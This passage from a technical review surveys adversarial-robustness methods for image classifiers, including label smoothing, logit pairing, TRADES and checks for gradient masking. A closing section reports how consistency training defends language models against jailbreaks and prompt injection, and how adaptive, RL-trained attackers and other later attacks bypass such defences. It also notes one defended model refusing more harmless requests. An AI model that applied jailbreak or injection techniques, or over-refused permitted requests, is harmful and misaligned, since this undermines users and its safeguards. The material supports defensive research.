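Pang and colleagues kept the most robust checkpoint of each network, so preventing a late decline in robustness cannot explain their gain of 0.7 to 0.8 points from uniform smoothing. Kanai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy, which may come well after robustness has peaked. Part of their gain from uniform smoothing could therefore come from reducing overfitting, which stopping earlier would also have done.

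Wei and colleagues attribute both the overfitting and the benefit of soft labels to features that several classes share. Wheels, for instance, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". They help separate a truck from a frog, but they also raise the automobile logit, and a one-hot label penalises that. Early in training, the network uses shared features because they lower the loss on balance. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further only by dropping them and relying on features unique to one class.

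They measured this by taking each feature's contribution to the logit of an image's own class, averaging these contributions over the attacked test images in that class, and computing the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities was 25.6 at the most robust epoch and 9.0 at the end of training. With distillation, the sum did not differ much between these two points. When single-step training suddenly lost almost all robustness, the sum dropped to 2.1.

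They also analyse a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. All the active features have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Adversarial training with one-hot labels gives the shared features a positive weight only if the perturbation limit is below

ε₀ = ½ (μ − σ/√π)

With smoothing of strength β, the threshold rises to

ε₁ = ½ (μ/(1 − β) − σ/√π)

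For μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.36 and 0.41. Without smoothing, the unique features keep a positive weight up to 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that increasing the weight on shared features, up to the weight on unique ones, makes the model more likely to classify an attacked example correctly.

However, the smoothing result follows almost directly from the loss Wei and colleagues chose. Their smoothed loss rewards higher logits for the wrong classes, and shared features are the ones that raise those logits. Real label smoothing stops rewarding a wrong class once its probability reaches the target. The model is also symmetric, so it cannot show why a teacher's labels would be better than uniform ones. The experiments show that shared features and robustness decline together, but not that one decline causes the other. Wei and colleagues define robust accuracy as accuracy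 on adversarial examples and do not mention AutoAttack.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports AutoAttack results for RSLAD, an earlier method that trains on a robust teacher's labels. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 46.44% with ordinary adversarial training and 51.25% with RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 21.78% and 26.46%. These gains of nearly five points are much larger than any from uniform smoothing, but softer labels alone don't explain them. The CIFAR-10 teacher was a larger network that had itself been adversarially trained, so its labels carry information that smoothing cannot supply. The baseline was also fairly weak, since Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 48.51% with one-hot labels.

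### Smoothing by class and by example

An adversarially trained network is often far more robust on some classes than on others. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the amount of smoothing affects this gap. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with smoothing of 0.2 for every class, then with 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% and 30.9% to 30.2% and 39.1%. Average accuracy barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%. Since each class has the same number of test images, the other eight must have lost about 1.5 points each on average. This comparison did not use AutoAttack.

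Their full method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), extends RSLAD by giving each class its own teacher temperature. After every epoch it lowers the temperature for classes whose loss is above average, which sharpens their labels, and raises it for the rest. They tested it with AutoAttack. "Worst" in the table means the least robust class on CIFAR-10 and the least robust tenth of classes on CIFAR-100.

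| Dataset | Network | RSLAD, average | RSLAD, worst | ABSLD, average | ABSLD, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.25% | 25.50% | 50.25% | 31.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2 | 50.67% | 23.90% | 48.71% | 30.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 26.46% | 3.70% | 25.39% | 5.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet-v2 | 26.32% | 3.30% | 24.57% | 6.70% |

Setting the smoothing by class raises robustness on the worst classes by 1.9 to 6.4 points but lowers the average by one to two points in every row. That may be worthwhile where an attacker can pick the weakest class, but Pang and colleagues measured a different benefit.

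Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, recommend more smoothing where learning is difficult, which seems to be the opposite advice. They rank individual training images by how often the network misclassifies them during training. On CIFAR-10, when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, accuracy on the 10,000 hardest images began to climb and robust accuracy on test images began to fall quickly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network fits the hard images only by memorising their labels, and that this drives robust overfitting. Removing hard images from the later part of training raised test accuracy under attack by more than it raised clean accuracy in ordinary training.

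In a linear classifier with two classes, the training gradient for an image is proportional to 1 − σ(d), where d is the image's score in favour of its correct class. An attack that lowers the score by 0.8 raises this factor from 0.27 to 0.45 for a hard image with d = 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.04 for an easy one with d = 4. Adversarial training therefore increases the gradient much more for the images that the network is least able to learn properly.

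Removing hard images requires a difficulty cut-off, and Lee and colleagues found no tractable way to choose the best one. Their alternative, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, keeps every image and smooths its label in proportion to the image's difficulty. An atypical or mislabelled image then gets a soft target that the network can match without memorising the image.

The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. A hard class contains many ordinary pictures that resemble another class, and sharper labels help the network tell the two classes apart. A hard image may be an outlier in any class, and a sharp label on it mostly encourages the network to memorise it. But hard classes probably contain a higher proportion of hard images, and for those images one method sharpens the label while the other softens it.

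## Pairing clean and adversarial outputs within adversarial training

Mosbach and colleagues found that adding adversarial logit pairing (ALP) to adversarial training, like adding smoothing or squeezing, sometimes raises accuracy under attack by a few percentage points. The gain could come from making the outputs for clean and adversarial images agree, or simply from making the logits smaller. Summers and Dinneen argued that smaller logits account for much of it.

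### How pairing shrinks the logits

For a class c, let z_c be the logit of the clean image and z̃_c that of its adversarial version. The pairing loss is ½(z_c − z̃_c)², and its gradients are

∂L/∂z_c = z_c − z̃_c and ∂L/∂z̃_c = z̃_c − z_c

An attack normally lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones. On the adversarial image, the pairing loss therefore pushes the correct logit up and the wrong logits down. The cross-entropy loss on that image already does this and is typically about ten times as large as the pairing loss. On the clean image, pairing pushes the correct logit down and the wrong logits up, much as squeezing or smoothing does. Summers and Dinneen argue that this effect on the clean image is pairing's main contribution.

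Suppose the first class is correct, and the logits are 5, 3 and 0 for the clean image and 3, 4 and 0 for its adversarial version. Pairing lowers the clean image's first logit and raises its second, which narrows that image's margin of 2.

Their second argument multiplies all the logits by a shared scale factor γ. The loss becomes ½(γz_c − γz̃_c)², and

∂L/∂γ = γ(z_c − z̃_c)²

For a positive γ this is never negative, so the pairing loss pushes the scale towards zero unless the two logits already agree. In the example, halving every logit cuts the loss summed over the classes from 2.5 to 0.625, although the adversarial image is still misclassified. Only the cross-entropy stops the shrinkage, because lowering it requires gaps between the logits.

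These arguments show which way the pairing loss pushes a network, but not how it affects the network once trained. A network can also reduce the loss to zero by giving the clean and adversarial images the same logits, however large, which would be real progress.

Summers and Dinneen trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the variance of its logits on clean test images was 8.31 with adversarial training and 4.02 with ALP. Adding logit squeezing to adversarial training without pairing gave, at the best strength, slightly more than half of ALP's accuracy gain under ten-step PGD. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength tested, probably because the two penalties together outweighed the cross-entropy loss.

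So smaller logits can explain part of ALP's gain under a ten-step attack. That part of the gain may not reflect robustness, because logit squeezing made Kanai and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks little or no more robust to a stronger, targeted attack.

### Separating pairing from squeezing

Expanding the squared distance shows where the two effects come from:

‖z − z̃‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z̃‖² − 2 z · z̃

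The first two terms are squeezing penalties, and only the third compares the images. Summers and Dinneen replaced this loss with

h(z, z̃) + b(‖z‖² + ‖z̃‖²)

where h is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities and b sets the amount of squeezing separately. Under ten-step PGD, this version scored 1.9 points above ALP and 5.6 points above adversarial training.

The final method, LRM ("logit regularization methods"), adds label smoothing of 0.1 and a form of mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks trained only on adversarial images, with a perturbation limit of 0.03. The SPSA column uses a sample of 1,000 images.

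| Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| LRM | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 barely changes accuracy, but the gradient-free attack SPSA lowers ALP's accuracy by another 2.2 points and LRM's by 3.2, while that of adversarial training barely changes. ALP's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.7, or seven images in the sample. Summers and Dinneen concluded that ALP and LRM probably mask gradients to some extent, in a way that even 1,000 PGD steps do not reveal, but that some of the gain is real. LRM's remaining lead of 2.5 points makes a real gain plausible for that method, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the new pairing loss from those of smoothing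 and mixup. LRM also loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy.

The benefit of ALP varied on other datasets. Under 20-step PGD, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.6 points on SVHN. It also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 5.3 points.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at a pairing penalty from a different direction. Their method, TRADES, starts from an identity:

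robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images the network misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so some allowed perturbation changes the predicted class.

Reducing one error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

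Whether a perturbation changes the prediction does not depend on the correct label, so a training penalty can compare the network's two outputs directly. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind, maximised over all allowed perturbations, is an upper bound on the boundary error. In the multi-class version that researchers commonly use, TRADES minimises

E_(x,y) [ CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

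The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. For the probabilities given by the logits 5, 3, 0 and 3, 4, 0, it is about 0.83.

The weight β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and then to 50.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and then to 81.7%.

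The proof does not guarantee that a trained network is robust. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic, and in practice PGD only approximates the maximum. If PGD gets stuck during training, the penalty underestimates the boundary error. The KL divergence has its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so TRADES begins each attack from a very small random displacement.

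### How TRADES differs from ALP

| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty compares | Logits, by squared distance | Probabilities, by KL divergence |
| What the training attack maximises | Cross-entropy with the label | The KL divergence itself |
| Label loss on adversarial images | In the published formula, but not in the released ImageNet network | None |
| Effect of adding a constant to one image's logits | Changes the penalty | None |

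The most important difference between ALP and TRADES may be the attack used in training. ALP's attack maximises the label loss, and ALP then penalises the distance between the clean image's logits and those of the resulting adversarial image, although another perturbation might change the logits more. TRADES uses PGD to maximise the same difference between clean and adversarial outputs that it penalises, so it trains against the worst case for its own penalty, as far as PGD can find it.

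TRADES has no label loss on adversarial images, so its robustness must come entirely from the pairing term. If the network misclassifies a clean image, that term pushes it towards the same mistake on the adversarial version, and only the cross-entropy on clean images corrects the error. The released ALP network that Engstrom and colleagues broke was also trained with clean cross-entropy and pairing. Since TRADES produces robust networks without a label loss on adversarial images, the lack of that loss cannot by itself explain the ALP network's failure.

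The last difference removes an irrelevant part of ALP's penalty. Adding 10 to all the adversarial logits in the example raises the squared distance from 5 to 285, but leaves the probabilities and the KL divergence unchanged. TRADES can still reward smaller logits, because shrinking all the logits towards zero moves both sets of probabilities towards uniform and the KL divergence towards zero.

### TRADES under AutoAttack

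Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with β = 6, had 84.92% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under PGD was 56.61% with 20 steps and 56.43% with 1,000. Croce and Hein later lowered this to 53.08% with AutoAttack, so the boundary error is at least 31.8%. AutoAttack also lowered the TRADES network's accuracy on MNIST from 95.60% to 92.83%.

A drop of about three points is ordinary for adversarially trained networks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, so TRADES still led by nine points. The CIFAR-10 results show no sign of severe gradient masking. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, left 59.43% accuracy, while the targeted gradient attack left 53.10%.

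Still, pairing itself may account for little of the nine-point lead. Pang and colleagues trained a network of the same design using ordinary adversarial training with better settings, and it scored 52.19%, within a point of TRADES. However, TRADES might also improve with similar tuning.

### Runs that only look robust

TRADES does not always train this well. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports that networks trained with identical settings can differ greatly depending on the random seed. These two ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, and the perturbation limit was 8/255:

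| Run | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is more accurate on clean images and under PGD, but only about half as accurate under AutoAttack. A researcher who used PGD to choose between the two would pick the wrong one. Square Attack also lowers accuracy far more than PGD does, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

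The study trained ten networks on CIFAR-100 for each combination of β and batch size, the number of images per weight update. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 0.1. The study counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
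|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A high learning rate also made instability more likely. With β = 3 and a batch of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01. Instability was also more common on datasets with more classes. With β = 1 and a batch of 256, it affected one run in six on CIFAR-10 and all ten on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes, it affected two of three runs at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network used β = 6, the most stable of the tested weights, which fits its modest drop under AutoAttack.

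Less weight on pairing causes more masking, possibly because the clean cross-entropy then dominates and the model can reduce the pairing term more easily by defeating the training attack than by flattening its outputs around each image. The study does not test this explanation.

### Detecting and repairing an unstable run

To find out when masking begins, the researchers measured whether PGD had converged. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

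FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x_k − x) · g

where x_k is the image after k attack steps and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss there. FOSC is zero if the attack has moved every pixel as far as the gradient suggests, and large if the gradient still points across the allowed range. In the earlier one-pixel example, with the negative margin as the loss, FOSC is 0 at the adversarial point +8. At the original image, where PGD gets trapped nearby, it is 8 × 0.5 = 4. FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would miss masking caused by rounding.

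In the unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under PGD barely changed. At the same time, the gradient's direction began to vary more between attack steps. In some epochs the network classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones, so the training attack was no longer producing harmful perturbations.

The researchers traced the change to the pairing term. Within epoch 102, the KL term's gradient with respect to the weights spiked on certain batches, as did the total gradient, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady. This fits their explanation that the network overfits to an attack that compares outputs only with other outputs. But the timing alone does not prove it, because a distorted loss surface could also cause the spikes.

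Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, after a large weight update that briefly lowered clean training accuracy. The proposed remedy imitates this. After every epoch, the training program checks FOSC on validation images. If the value exceeds a threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch (about 5% of the total) and excludes the affected network from selection.

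| Runs | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42% | 24.40% | 20.09% |
| Unstable | 54.24% | 27.63% | 12.92% |
| Same seeds with the remedy | 52.90% | 24.50% | 19.99% |

The remedy restored the accuracy of regular runs under AutoAttack, but the comparison covers only one configuration and doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of not selecting a network with high FOSC. Using a larger β may be a simpler remedy. When the researchers lowered the learning rate during training, all three runs with β = 6 were stable and averaged 24.40% under AutoAttack, while the three with β = 1 averaged 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

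### Pairing prompts in language models

Consistency training applies the same idea to chatbots. It pairs a clean prompt with a "wrapped" version that adds misleading or manipulative text, and trains the model to respond alike to both. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on the two prompts, much as ALP does with logits.

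BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark, but the model also refused more harmless requests. The benchmark included types of jailbreak that were in the training data and types that were not. Nobody had optimised the jailbreaks against the trained model, so the 2.9% is no more conclusive than an image classifier's accuracy under a weak attack.

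In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran a harder test, using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT against one set of fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time with BCT and 29.6% with ACT. ACT did better against the trained attackers, which succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for BCT. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but neither withstood the trained attacker.

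A third version comes closer to TRADES. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) let the model answer the wrapped prompt and penalised its KL divergence from a frozen copy given the clean prompt. This method and BCT performed almost equally against fixed jailbreaks. On two Qwen3 models, trained attackers succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests against BCT, and on 0% and 1% against the new method.

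Pairing can also worsen the behaviour it is meant to reduce, depending on what is paired. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that pairing internal activations increased a Gemma model's distress-like responses to repeated rejection, whereas BCT nearly eliminated them.

Unlike ALP and TRADES, these methods train on a fixed set of wrapped prompts and do not search for new ones as the model changes. Their best results therefore depend heavily on the strength of the attacker used to test them. Shah and colleagues did not test attacks that use the model's gradients, and they acknowledge that such attacks might evade both defences.

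## Comparing the cases and testing for a failed attack

The table compares the first accuracy reported for each regulariser with its accuracy under the strongest later attack. Datasets and perturbation limits differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Regulariser and dataset | Adversarial examples in training | First reported accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest later attack | What exposed the gap |
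|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, ImageNet | Yes | 27.9% | 0.6% (another network) | Up to 1,000 steps instead of ten |
| CLP, MNIST | No | 62.4% (retrained network) | 4.1% | Larger steps and 10,000 restarts |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | No | 86.4% | 2.6% (retrained network) | Larger steps, restarts, then Square Attack |
| Label smoothing of 0.9, CIFAR-10 | No | 74.83% | 0.15% | Starting points chosen to vary the logits |
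| Squeezing with Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10 | No | 52.30% | 40.94% | Margin loss and 1,000 steps |
| Defensive distillation, MNIST | No | 99.55% of targeted attacks failed | 3.6% failed | Dividing the logits by the training temperature |
| Overconfidence through temperature, film reviews | No | 54.35% | 17.82% | Recalibrating the temperature |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 in adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 57.31% | 53.00% | AutoAttack |
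| Strong smoothing in one-step adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Yes, one-step | 72.9% | 29.7% | Attack guided by a second network |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 56.61% | 53.08% | AutoAttack |
| TRADES, unstable run, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 28.72% | 10.42% | Square Attack, within AutoAttack |

The ALP row compares two different networks, because Kannan and colleagues released a different network from the one that produced their published figure. They released no CLP or squeezing networks, so the squeezing row compares their published figure with the result for a retrained network, and the first figure in the CLP row comes from the short attack in the re-test.

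The network trained with many-step adversarial training and label smoothing lost only about four points of accuracy, as did the regular TRADES network. The many-step network lost just as much without smoothing, falling from 56.60% to 52.19%, so smoothing accounted for almost none of its drop. But training on adversarial examples does not guarantee a small drop. ALP, one-step training with strong smoothing and the unstable TRADES run all used them, and each lost more than half of its reported accuracy. This is probably because the training attack had stopped finding images that fooled the network, so training had few errors to correct.

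Squeezing with noise is unusual because it lost only 11 points despite using no adversarial examples in training. The small loss may mean that the network is partially robust, or that it was tested less thoroughly, since no AutoAttack result for it appears to exist.

The attacks also failed for different reasons. Distillation made the gradient round to zero, squeezing left small peaks in the loss that trapped the attack, and label smoothing produced gradients that led away from the adversarial examples. Rescaling the logits repairs an attack on a distilled network, but it would have done little against the label-smoothed network of Fu and colleagues. No single check would therefore have caught every case.

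### Running the same attack harder

No check on an attack can confirm that a network is robust. If a new attack lowers the accuracy, that alone shows the old figure was too high. If the accuracy stays the same, the network may be robust, or the new attack may fail for the same reason as the old one.

The simplest check is to run the attack for more steps until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, the attack stopped too early, as it did with ALP. The attack may still have missed stronger adversarial examples even after accuracy levels off, because PGD can stay at a low local maximum of the loss for 1,000 steps as easily as for 20. Extra steps barely changed the accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's networks trained with logit regularisation, but SPSA still lowered it.

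Searching over step sizes can get an attack past some of those peaks. Long steps can jump over a narrow peak, while short steps follow a winding slope more closely, and nobody knows in advance which a network requires. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend a full grid of step sizes and numbers of steps, combined with many restarts. The search still fails when a peak is wider than the longest step, or when the gradient is exactly zero and a step of any size leaves the input unchanged.

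Restarts help when only some starting points lead to an adversarial example. If a share p of starting points succeeds on an image, finding an adversarial example with 95% probability takes about 3/p restarts. If one in 10,000 succeeds, the attack needs about 30,000 restarts, three times as many as the MNIST re-test used. The choice of starting points can matter more than their number, as it did for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network.

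### Changing what the attack maximises

If an image has no adversarial example within the limit, an attack can't find one, whichever loss it uses. Different losses should therefore give similar accuracies on a robust network, and a large disagreement means at least one attack is failing. One of Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed networks failed this check, losing more than half of its accuracy when the attack used the margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

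Agreement between the two standard losses proves much less. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network scored almost the same under attacks using either loss, although nearly every image had an adversarial example. Both losses reward lowering the correct logit, so both can fail together. Ma and colleagues found that, on four published defences, PGD succeeded more often when it ignored the correct logit and only raised the largest wrong one. In one example, moving the image in the direction that lowers the correct logit barely changed the margin, but moving it the opposite way brought it much closer to misclassification. The attack had to raise the correct logit to succeed, which neither standard loss encourages.

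Temperature rescaling tests only whether an attack failed because of the model's confidence. It takes little computation and detects failed attacks on defensive distillation and overconfident text classifiers. It misses any distortion that rescaling doesn't remove, including peaks in the margin and wrong logits that barely respond to the image. A single fixed procedure can also fail, as simple recalibration did on Raina and colleagues' underconfident model.

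### Avoiding the network's own gradient

Examples transferred from an undefended network provide a strong test of a white-box attack, because the white-box attack should leave the defended network with lower accuracy than the transferred examples do. If it leaves higher accuracy, as it did for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, the white-box attack has failed. But a transfer attack that fails may just have used a poor source network. *Guidance Through Surrogate* attributes the weakness of such attacks to noise in the examples that is specific to the source network's weights.

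In the same paper, Feature Scattering and a related defence generally passed the usual tests, which Athalye and colleagues had proposed. These include checking that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones. Feature Scattering still lost almost all its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the paper's guided attack.

Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. If one of them beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack is failing, which is how the unstable TRADES runs were discovered. If none does, that is only weak evidence that the gradient attack is working, because gradient-free attacks vary greatly in strength, as SPSA and Square Attack did on the squeezed MNIST network. A report that a defence "resists black-box attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attack and the number of queries.

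### Attacks designed for the defence

A researcher who knows how a defence works can look for how it might mislead an attack. Ma and colleagues did this for imbalanced gradients and tested 17 defences based on adversarial training. On six of them, their attack reduced accuracy by more than two points beyond the best earlier single attack. An ensemble version also beat AutoAttack on most of the 17, so even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a defence's accuracy under attack, which a later attack may lower.

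Designed attacks can find failures that every standard check misses, but they depend on a correct diagnosis. If the designer blames overconfidence when the real problem is a peak in the loss, the new attack may fail as well. The result also depends on effort, and researchers testing their own defence have little reason to keep going after the first few attempts fail. A long list of unsuccessful designed attacks is better evidence for a defence than a short one, though there is no rule for how long it has to be.

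### Unbounded attacks and loss plots

An attack with no perturbation limit should bring accuracy to zero. This check would have caught the failed cross-entropy attack on the ballot classifier.

However, gradient masking is still possible when an unbounded attack reduces accuracy to 0%. Suppose each image has an adversarial example at a distance of 4/255, but the gradients lead PGD away from it, and PGD finds another only at 40/255. The unbounded attack reduces accuracy to 0%, but under the usual limit of 8/255, measured accuracy is 100% even though the network has no robustness at that limit.

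A network whose loss looks smooth in a plot can still be easy to fool. Such plots usually follow two random directions, along which the small effects of changing each input value mostly cancel in the margin, as they do with Gaussian noise. If the margin's gradient has the same size in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the plot typically shows about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of the change that an attack of the same size would cause.

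A bumpy plot is not conclusive either, as the ALP network on MNIST had one and still withstood 10,000 restarts on most images.

### What a certified lower bound would add

These checks can only lower an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certified lower bound holds against any future attack, because a proof covers every allowed perturbation of each image counted.

The robust accuracy of Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed CIFAR-10 network is known only to lie between 0% and 40.94%. A proof that the network is robust on 35% of the images would show that most of the measured accuracy is real. If the proof covered only 2%, we could hardly tell whether the network was fragile or the proof method was weak.

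Proofs of robustness are usually weak for networks trained without certification in mind. One simple method estimates an upper bound on how much each layer can amplify a change, then multiplies these bounds together. If each bound is only 1.5 times too large, the product over 20 layers is about 3,300 times too large, and so is the margin an image needs to count as safe.

Researchers usually address this by training the network to make the bound large. Mosbach and colleagues note that this training may interfere with the defence under study. The proof would then apply to a network trained with both a logit penalty and a certification method, and would be little evidence about the penalty alone. They also noted in 2018 that these methods did not yet scale to ImageNet, the dataset used for the largest claim about ALP. Randomised smoothing can't replace these methods because it certifies the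 result of a vote, not the original network's single answer.

### Applying the checks to a 2026 proposal

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* includes a recent logit penalty that these checks can be applied to. The paper's theory links adversarial examples to pixels where the image and the loss gradient are both large, and its training method hides those pixels.

The method starts from a CIFAR-10 network trained in the ordinary way. In each batch, it selects the images that the network misclassifies or classifies with a confidence below 0.2. It scores every pixel value by the product of the normalised value and its normalised gradient, ignoring the sign. For a ResNet-18, it then blends random noise into the highest-scoring 20% to 25% of values in each colour channel and trains the network on the resulting images. At test time, the network receives the original image.

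The second version adds two terms. One penalises the variance of the K logits within each image:

(1/K) Σ_k (z_k − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average logit. This is logit squeezing with the average subtracted first. The other term pulls the network's output on the masked image towards its output on a blank image that has the same average brightness everywhere. Both versions use less training time than TRADES. The table gives accuracy at a limit of 8/255. APGD-DLR is the same attack as APGD-CE, but with the difference of logits ratio as its loss.

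| Network | Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18 | Masking and logit terms | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ViT-Tiny | TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
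| ViT-Tiny | Masking | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny | Masking and logit terms | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Masking and logit terms | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |

Changing the attack's loss is enough to expose a defence that only masks gradients. On ResNet-18, robust accuracy is at most 1.28% under a different loss, so the 77% measured with cross-entropy was almost entirely a failure of the attack. The paper interprets the difference as robustness specific to one attack objective, but an attacker can choose the objective. It also states that the tested network has no gradient-obfuscation mechanism, meaning that nothing alters the input at test time. Label smoothing doesn't alter the input either, but it masks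 gradients through the weights it produces.

The logit terms raise ResNet-18's accuracy under APGD-DLR to 43.29%, a point above TRADES, but under APGD-CE accuracy falls by half to 36.92%, seven points below TRADES. This lower figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it comes from one attack. The network classifies 87.64% of images correctly without an attack. APGD-CE fools it on 50.72% of all images and APGD-DLR on 44.35%. These add up to more than 87.64%, so an attacker who tried both could in principle fool the network on every image, though the table does not show how far the two sets overlap.

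The two cross-entropy columns show a further warning sign. PGD and APGD-CE both maximise the same loss for 20 steps and differ mainly in how the step size is set. On ResNet-18, their results differ by about half a point or less for TRADES and for masking alone, but by about 26 points with the logit terms. This last gap is slightly larger on the other two architectures. The added terms seem to have made the loss harder to maximise with fixed steps.

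The variance penalty may contribute little. Its weight on ResNet-18 is 0.00005, so an image with one logit of 10 and nine of 0, which has a variance of 9, adds 0.00045 to the loss. The blank-image term has a weight of 0.8. Since a blank image carries almost no information about the class, matching its output discourages confident predictions, much as label smoothing does. That term may account for most of the change, but the table has no row for either term alone.

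The paper says it does not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation, and it recommends testing with more than one loss. Its protocol also lists Carlini and Wagner's attack, Square Attack and the targeted version of FAB at the last epoch of training, but two of the three networks reported with the logit terms come from an earlier epoch. The protocol includes no transfer attack, no search over step sizes and no gradient attack longer than 20 steps. A transfer attack would be particularly easy to test, because the examples could come from the ordinary network in the table. The training code also leaves the network in evaluation mode after computing the gradients, which deserves a separate test because restoring the normal training mode weakened the effect.

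### Current practice and automated attacks

Recent work on language models supports the same view of evaluation as the older work on images. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They want evaluations to assume an attacker who adapts to the defence and uses considerable resources.

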